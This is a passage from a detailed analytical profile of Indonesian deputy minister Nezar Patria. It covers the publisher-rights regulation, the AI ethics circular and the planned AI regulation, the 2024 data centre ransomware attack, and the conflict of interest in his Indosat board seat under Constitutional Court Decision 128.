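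The second claim has little support in Nezar's case. Fulcrum names the volunteer groups led by Budi Arie and the new deputy minister for villages, and it gives the 2019 campaign position of Rosan Roeslani, the new deputy minister for state enterprises. For Nezar, it gives only the label. The Jakarta Post's analysis instead notes that he came from the ministry of Thohir, who had worked on the president's 2019 campaign. Nezar had by then held two successive jobs under Thohir. So patronage may have helped him, but it was probably Thohir's, and he was also the only appointee whose qualifications the critics accepted.

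Fulcrum also pointed out that some of Widodo's supporters who had been student activists in 1998 had strong feelings against Prabowo Subianto and leaned towards his rival Ganjar Pranowo in the coming election. Widodo had not promoted them, but he gave a post to Nezar, whom Prabowo's soldiers had abducted. Prabowo was then Widodo's defence minister, so he and Nezar were already serving in the same government 15 months before Prabowo became president.

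### A deputy minister's work

The new appointees had little time, and Fulcrum expected them to be lame ducks because the ministries had already settled their plans and budgets for the following year. Budi Arie's first task was to finish the towers. Nezar often spoke for the ministry, and the headlines that ANTARA collected under his name covered online gambling, investment by Microsoft and Apple, a digital creative hub for young people in Aceh, and an assessment of Indonesia's readiness for AI. The issue most familiar to him was a regulation on news publishers and digital platforms.

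### Regulation 32: platforms and publishers

Advertising money had moved from the news media to companies such as Google and Meta, which also carried the media's work. In 2021 a Press Council team drafted rules requiring the platforms to support publishers, according to Green Network's *Perpres Publisher Right untuk Mendukung Jurnalisme Berkualitas dan Keberlanjutan Industri Pers*. Nezar had left the council two years earlier, so the idea did not start with him. Widodo signed the resulting regulation, Presidential Regulation 32 of 2024, on 20 February 2024, and it took effect six months later. He said it had taken "a long period and a rigorous debate", according to Cabinet Secretariat's *Gov't Issues Regulation on Publisher Rights* (2024).

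The official text, from the Presiden Republik Indonesia (2024), gives the platforms six duties:

- They must not spread or make money from news content that breaks the press law, once someone has reported it to them.
- They must make their best effort to give priority to news from press companies.
- They must treat all press companies fairly.
- They must run training and programmes that support responsible journalism.
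- They must make their best effort to design news algorithms that favour quality journalism, in line with democratic values, diversity and the law.
- They must cooperate with press companies.

Only companies that the Press Council has verified receive the priority, fair treatment and cooperation. This gave commercial value to the disputed verification policy from Nezar's second term on the council.

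The regulation requires platforms and publishers to set out their cooperation in an agreement. The cooperation can take the form of paid licences, a share of revenue, aggregate data about readers, or anything else they agree on. The regulation sets no price and does not make payment compulsory, since a platform could apparently comply by sharing data alone.

Google had warned in July 2023 that an earlier draft would reduce the variety of news online, because it gave an outside body power over what could appear and who could earn from advertising. After the signing, Meta said it understood that it would not have to pay for news that publishers chose to post on its services. That reading is easy to defend because the wording on payment is loose.

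If a platform and a publisher have a dispute, either can seek arbitration or another form of settlement outside the ordinary courts. The Press Council appoints a committee, which under the regulation "facilitates" arbitration, monitors whether platforms meet their duties and makes recommendations to the communications minister. Nezar overstated the committee's powers when he told VOI that it would act as a referee and resolve disputes. The regulation contains no penalties, so a platform that ignored the committee would mainly risk a complaint to the minister.

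He also miscounted the committee's members. He said there were ten, five from the Press Council and five outside experts, but the regulation allows up to 11, including one from his own ministry. The coordinating minister for political, legal and security affairs picks the experts, so the government chooses six of the 11 members on a full committee. If the members cannot reach a consensus, they decide by majority vote. The government would also choose most of the members of a smaller committee, because the council and the experts must have equal numbers and the ministry always has one seat.

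The committee supervises platforms and has no authority over newsrooms. Its experts must not have ties to platforms or press companies, and it has to work independently and report to the public every year. Nezar insisted that the regulation protected press freedom, according to an ANTARA headline. He told VOI that it covered only commercialised news and did not apply to individual content creators, even if they were journalists. In VOI's *Publisher Rights Rules To Save Media Ecosystems*, he described it as a framework in which platforms and press companies could negotiate deals that benefited both.

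His defence works for most of the regulation but less well for the first duty. In 2010, as head of AJI, he had objected that the ministry's draft rules on blocking content did not exempt the press. Regulation 32 also relies on complaints, and it applies to news. It is narrower than that draft because its standard is the press law rather than a vague idea of decency. Still, a platform that receives a complaint has to judge whether a story complies, and the safest choice for a cautious company is to take it down. In 2010 Nezar would probably have asked for a clearer safeguard.

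The money was slow to arrive. After the ministry became Komdigi in October 2024, Nezar was urging platforms to follow through on cooperation with publishers that they had delayed or only partly completed, according to VOI's *Government Encourages Digital Platform Companies To Realize Cooperation With Media*. He could do little more than ask, because he had no penalties to impose.

### The AI ethics circular

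Indonesia's first government guidelines on AI ethics were even softer. Budi Arie signed Circular 9 of 2023 on 19 December and issued it three days later, according to VOI's *Kominfo Officially Issues Ministerial Circular On Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2023). ANTARA's *Kemenkominfo luncurkan pedoman etika AI* (2023) reports that he addressed it to businesses and to public and private operators of electronic systems that do AI programming. The circular has three parts, according to DataGuidance, a legal information service: ethical values, how to put them into practice, and responsibility in using and developing AI. A preview in the ministry's magazine, Kominfo's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), named transparency, accountability, democracy, security and humanity among the principles.

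According to VOI's *After The SE, Kominfo Working On AI Regulations That Are Legally Binding*, Budi Arie said at the launch that the circular was not legally binding and that the ministry would handle violations under existing laws on personal data and on electronic information. AJI had challenged part of the latter, the ITE law, when Nezar led it. A week before the launch, Budi Arie had called the guideline "just a starter" in Tempo's *Kominfo Ministry to Launch Ethical Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

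Nezar's visible role was to explain and defend the ministry's AI ethics guidelines. He presented them while the ministry was still drafting them, in VOI's *Following the Footsteps of Other Countries, Kominfo is Preparing AI Ethics Gguidelines*, but the article does not show that he wrote them. In January 2024, he acknowledged in VOI's *Kominfo Is Investigating The Preparation Of AI Regulations* that many people had asked what use a circular was. He answered that "soft regulation" could guide the industry and become the basis for stronger rules.

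In his longer interview with VOI, he worried about invented information, discrimination, copyright and misleading customer service. He wanted developers to test AI applications against existing rules before releasing them, as financial companies often did, and suggested postponing AI in labour-intensive industries. He was less sure of the law abroad. He said that the European Union had sorted artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, into four levels of risk. The EU's levels in fact apply to ordinary AI systems according to their use. (The interview is a rough translation, so some of the confusion may not be his.)

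The binding rules did not appear before Widodo left office. On 2 October 2024, less than three weeks before Widodo's term ended, Nezar still spoke of a law the government would prepare later. He promised in InfoKomputer's *Kominfo pastikan penyusunan regulasi AI utamakan prinsip inovasi* (2024) that neither the circular nor the law would hold back innovation.

### The data centre attack

The ministry's worst failure in these years was in basic computer security. On 20 June 2024, ransomware, malicious software that locks data until the owner pays, hit a temporary national data centre in Surabaya. The attack disrupted immigration checks at airports and affected more than 200 government bodies. The attackers demanded $8 million, and the government refused to pay. Officials then admitted they had no backup for most of the data there.

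Campaigners called on Budi Arie to resign, but he stayed. Semuel Abrijani Pangerapan, the director general responsible for the ministry's digital applications, stepped down on 4 July and said he took moral responsibility. By then the attackers had given away a key to unlock the data.

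## Deputy minister under Prabowo, 2024 to 2026

### The renamed ministry

Budi Arie lost the ministry when Prabowo became president on 20 October 2024, but Nezar stayed. Prabowo swore him in as deputy minister the next day, under a new minister, Meutya Hafid, a former television reporter who had become a Golkar politician. Prabowo also renamed the ministry from Kominfo to Komdigi.

Komdigi has five directorates general, which cover digital infrastructure, technology for government, the digital ecosystem, supervision of the internet, and public communication and the media. The one for digital infrastructure manages the radio spectrum that telecom companies use, and the one for the digital ecosystem has a directorate for artificial intelligence. The secretariat of the independent Press Council is also part of the ministry.

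Nezar is the first deputy, and the second is Angga Raka Prabowo, a politician from the president's party, Gerindra. The general rules on deputy ministers give neither man a fixed portfolio. One judge listed a deputy's duties in Mahkamah Konstitusi's *Putusan Nomor 128/PUU-XXIII/2025* (2025), a Constitutional Court ruling that later affected Nezar directly. They are to help the minister make decisions, monitor the ministry's work, stand in for the minister at events and take on special tasks.

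In practice, Nezar handles much of the AI policy. *Indonesia Prepares Presidential Regulation and National Roadmap to Govern AI Development* (Raidi, 2025) described him as leading that work. The division of work between him and Angga is not strict, since Angga features in *Pemerintah Siapkan Perpres hingga Etika AI* (CNN Indonesia, 2026), a report on the same planned rules.

At least one of Meutya's decisions as minister resembles what Nezar used to campaign against. In February 2026 she ordered a block on the page where users log in to Wikipedia and its sister sites, because the foundation that runs them had not registered with the ministry. Rights groups called this authoritarian, and in April the government threatened to block Wikipedia entirely. Nezar, now a senior official of the ministry that enforces the order, had fought a ministry draft on blocking websites when he headed AJI in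 2010.

### Prabowo and the survivors

Nezar had questioned Prabowo long before he worked for him. *Ex-PRD leader Budiman says Prabowo admitted abducting activists in 2002 interview* (Dirgantara, 2023) reports that Budiman Sudjatmiko, a former PRD chairman, said on a talk show in July 2023 that he and Nezar had interviewed Prabowo in 2002. According to Sudjatmiko, Prabowo admitted abducting activists but said he had released everyone he took and did not know what had happened to those who never came home.

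This is a 21-year-old memory, and the report of it is inconsistent. Dirgantara quotes Sudjatmiko as saying both that he asked about the abductions and that he "forgot to convey it". The article also counts him among the abducted, although according to its own notes he was in custody from August 1996 until December 1999. He may also have had a motive to be kind to Prabowo, since three weeks after the broadcast he appeared with him in Semarang to launch PraBu, a movement backing Prabowo's presidential campaign.

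Still, Prabowo's admission is fairly believable, because it didn't serve his interests. It matches what he reportedly told the Officers' Honour Council in 1998, but not his 2014 campaign team's version. His claim that he returned everyone is less believable, because Desmond Mahesa said he met three of the missing men in captivity. If Sudjatmiko remembers correctly, Nezar heard Prabowo's account in person 22 years before joining his government.

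Prabowo made two other survivors deputy ministers in October 2024. Faisol Reza went to the industry ministry, and Mugiyanto, whom soldiers had seized at the Klender flat on the same day as Nezar, went to the human rights ministry.

Mugiyanto's position is more awkward than Nezar's. He spent years searching for the missing and leading their families' association, and he now helps run the ministry that those families would expect to take up the case. Nezar gave up the search to become a journalist and has no official responsibility for the case. He was also already in his job when Prabowo took over and would have had to resign to avoid serving under him, while Mugiyanto accepted a new post.

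Human rights campaigners accuse Prabowo of turning his victims into allies so that the abductions stop being a problem for him. His remark in the December 2023 debate that former foes now supported him is good evidence for this. Survivors who joined him have tended to describe it as reconciliation. Sudjatmiko, a former political prisoner, was more casual in 2023, asking why they should not talk to Prabowo about it one day.

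Even if a survivor forgives his own abduction, that does not settle the cases of people who never came back. The criticism applies only partly to Nezar, because Widodo, not Prabowo, brought him into government. But Prabowo got much the same benefit by keeping him.

Yulius Selvanus, the captain whom Nezar identified in court, now also holds public office with Prabowo's backing. He ran for governor of North Sulawesi as the candidate of Prabowo's party and took office in February 2025.

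### The Indosat appointment

On 28 May 2025, shareholders of Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison appointed Nezar president commissioner, according to IDNFinancials, a financial news site. Indosat is Indonesia's second-largest mobile operator, with 94 million customers. Groups from Qatar and Hong Kong control it, and the Indonesian state has a minority stake. Nezar had not yet left Pegadaian, so for some weeks he was a commissioner of both companies while serving as deputy minister.

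Nezar has a clear conflict of interest. He is one of the three most senior people in Komdigi, which manages the spectrum Indosat needs and supervises its industry. As Indosat's president commissioner, he also has a duty to the company.

Angga has the same problem at Indosat's main competitor. Industry.co.id lists him as president commissioner of Telkom, which owns the largest mobile operator, Telkomsel, after its shareholder meeting of 8 June 2026. So the regulator's two deputy ministers headed the supervisory boards of the two biggest companies in the sector. Perhaps their interests balance each other out, but that would do little to protect smaller operators.

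Nezar's appointment was part of a wider practice of putting state officials on company boards. IDNFinancials also reported that Telkom's shareholders had appointed several to its board the day before. In August 2025, petitioners told the Constitutional Court that 30 deputy ministers were serving as commissioners.

The legal argument for such appointments was that the 2008 law on ministries barred ministers from company boards but did not mention their deputies. In August 2020 the Constitutional Court said that the ban applied to deputies as well, because the president appoints and dismisses them in the same way. But the court dismissed that case because the petitioners lacked standing, so the statement was part of its reasoning but not its verdict. According to the new petition, the government did not treat the statement as binding.

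### Decision 128 and the two-year grace period

The Constitutional Court (Mahkamah Konstitusi) rejected this argument on 28 August 2025. It held that the reasoning in a ruling is as binding as the verdict, and that the government should have complied since 2020. By that standard, Nezar should have left Pegadaian when he became a deputy minister in 2023 and should not have accepted the post at Indosat.

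The new verdict explicitly bars deputy ministers from holding another state office, serving as commissioners or directors of state or private companies, or leading organisations that depend on the national or regional budget. The petition was mainly about state companies, but the words "or private" mean that the ban applies regardless of who owns Indosat. The judges argued that deputies need to concentrate on their ministries and that a commissioner's job also takes time. They also cited the need for government free from conflicts of interest, which is more important in Nezar's case because he could be on both sides of a decision about spectrum even if he had time for both jobs.

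The court gave the government up to two years to replace the officials concerned, which means until 28 August 2027. The Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Court Bans Deputy Ministers from Holding Concurrent Positions* (2025), its English summary, describes this as time to find people with the expertise to manage state enterprises. That leaves a slight doubt about whether the grace period also protects a seat at a private company. It probably does, because the ruling grants the two years for deputy ministers' double posts in general. (The grace period is itself only in the reasoning, so it depends on the principle that the court had just used against the government.)

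Two of the nine judges dissented. Daniel Yusmic Foekh thought the rule could be looser for deputies, since the minister is fully responsible for the ministry. Arsul Sani objected to the procedure. The judges decided four weeks after the petition arrived, without hearing from the government, which had publicly defended the double posts, or from the deputies who risked losing their seats. Sani's complaint is reasonable, but a longer hearing would not have removed the conflict at Indosat.

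Nezar was still Indosat's president commissioner in July 2026, ten months after the ruling. Santara, a marketing site, does not list him among the board changes from the shareholders' meeting on 5 May 2026. TelecomTV's *IOH CEO gets five-year extension as AI strategy pays off* is stronger evidence, because it quotes him as president commissioner, endorsing the chief executive and the company's plan to expand "sovereign AI". Converge Digest's *Indosat Extends Vikram Sinha’s CEO Term as Operator Expands Sovereign AI Strategy* (2026) dates that news to 6 July. The grace period probably makes it lawful for him to have kept the post, though the court's reasons for the ban applied the whole time.

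### The AI regulation

Nezar's main project under Prabowo has been to replace the voluntary AI ethics circular of 2023 with binding rules. In VOI's *Komdigi Prepares Presidential Decree For More Binding AI Regulations*, he announced a national roadmap and an AI regulation. He wanted both issued as presidential regulations, which would apply to every government institution. The Japan International Cooperation Agency and the American firm Boston Consulting Group helped with the roadmap, although the policy was meant to reduce dependence on foreigners.

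The government first promised the AI regulation for 2025, but the deadline has slipped several times. Juwita (2025), in *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move*, reported in October that it would come in early 2026, and RRI's *Indonesia Moves Toward National AI Regulation* (2026) repeated that date in January. The ministry announced on 27 July that drafting was complete, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced completion of drafting* (2026).

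A day later, Nezar said the ministries had finished their review and the draft was waiting for the president's approval (MLex, *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork*, 2026). But on 20 October, Liputan6 still described the rules as in preparation (*Indonesia Siapkan Aturan Etika AI dan Peta Jalan Nasional*, 2026), and Prabowo had apparently not signed them by early December. If Nezar's account in July was accurate, the delay since then has been at the palace rather than in his ministry.

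The plan's dates show the delay. *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, gives the period as 2025 to 2029 and lists subjects including ethics, talent, infrastructure, data, research and investment. The draft regulation starts in 2026, and most of that year has also passed.

Reuters' *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programmes* (2026) describes a draft, which the agency saw in June, on how ministries and regional governments should adopt AI. Widianto (2026), in *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs*, quotes its aim of using AI "especially in the president's priority programs", which include Prabowo's $15 billion free-meals scheme. The government believes its AI strategy could raise GDP by 12% by 2030, which looks very optimistic for a plan that had not formally started by mid-2026. Fitrianggraeni and Putri,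 writing for an Indonesian law firm, summarise the draft's long-term plans as reforming the curriculum from primary school to university and training workers with the help of AI.

The ethics rules are closer to what Nezar has been asking for since 2023. At a conference on 6 August, he discussed a regulation that would address the risks of increasingly autonomous AI systems (Kurniawan, 2026). Officials said it would require human oversight and set stricter rules for riskier uses.

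By July 2026 Nezar planned to pursue a full AI law after the presidential regulation. On 17 November Commission I, the parliamentary committee responsible for communications, proposed an AI bill for the 2027 legislative programme. Inclusion in the programme would be only a first step towards a law. *Komisi I DPR Usulkan RUU Kecerdasan Artifisial Masuk Prolegnas 2027* (Putra, 2026) reports that the committee wanted to catch up with neighbouring countries.

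The ministry has continued to promise new rules. In November 2026 Nezar responded to the risk of cyberattacks by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026) reports that the ministry was preparing regulation and working with the national cyber agency, BSSN.

He has also spoken in favour of a planned data protection authority. On 21 July he said in RRI's *Indonesia Finalizes AI Roadmap and Data Protection Regulation* (2026) that it would "operate independently" but send its reports to the president through Komdigi. That arrangement would limit its independence, which matters because the authority would presumably have to judge the government's handling of data, including failures like the one behind the 2024 data centre attack.

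### Sovereignty and dependence on foreign technology

Nezar's other recurring theme is AI sovereignty, the idea that Indonesia should control the AI it depends on. In July 2026, Republika's *Wamenkomdigi* (2026) reported that the government planned to become more self-reliant through local AI models, computing infrastructure and trained people. On 14 November, Nezar argued that sovereignty mattered for managing the country's digital ecosystem (Prayoga, 2026, *Wamen Nezar*). This is government policy rather than a personal cause, and Meutya had said in October that AI development must stay under Indonesian control.

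His complaint about the technology industry is more pointed. Prayoga (2026) reported in *Industri Teknologi Indonesia Masih Didominasi Distributor, Komdigi Dorong Lahirnya Inovator* that on 24 November the ministry wanted more innovators in an industry that distributors still dominate, with too many Indonesian companies selling technology that others developed.

Indosat offers Sahabat-AI, a language model built for Indonesian languages, but it also sells access to Google's Gemini with its mobile data and has a partnership with the American chipmaker Nvidia. A government policy that favours local models and domestic computing would help Indosat, whose board Nezar headed. None of these reports shows that he used his government post to favour the company. But he promoted sovereign AI for both the company and the state in the same month, and an outsider would struggle to tell which role he was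 speaking in.

His wish for Indonesia to adopt AI quickly also conflicts somewhat with sovereignty. In mid-July the ministry set out four steps to close the country's AI gap, focused on education, health, financial services and the public sector, according to CNN Indonesia's *Komdigi Ungkap 4 Langkah Strategis Tutup Kesenjangan AI di Indonesia* (2026). Schools and hospitals that want good AI soon will mostly have to use foreign models, at least at first. In GovInsider's *Indonesia's AI conundrum*, Nezar said that the national strategy would rest on "balancing innovation and regulation". He had said much the same under Widodo, and it does not settle how much foreign technology Indonesia should accept in the meantime.

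*Wamenkomdigi Usulkan 4 Langkah Strategis Jaga Keberlanjutan Media di Era AI* (Santosa, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 he proposed four steps to help the news media survive in the age of AI, covering regulation, copyright, governance and the wider media ecosystem. Copyright is the most useful addition, because Regulation 32 covers platforms that distribute news and does not specify whether AI companies must pay for the articles they train on. But new rules for AI companies would need penalties, which Regulation 32 lacks.
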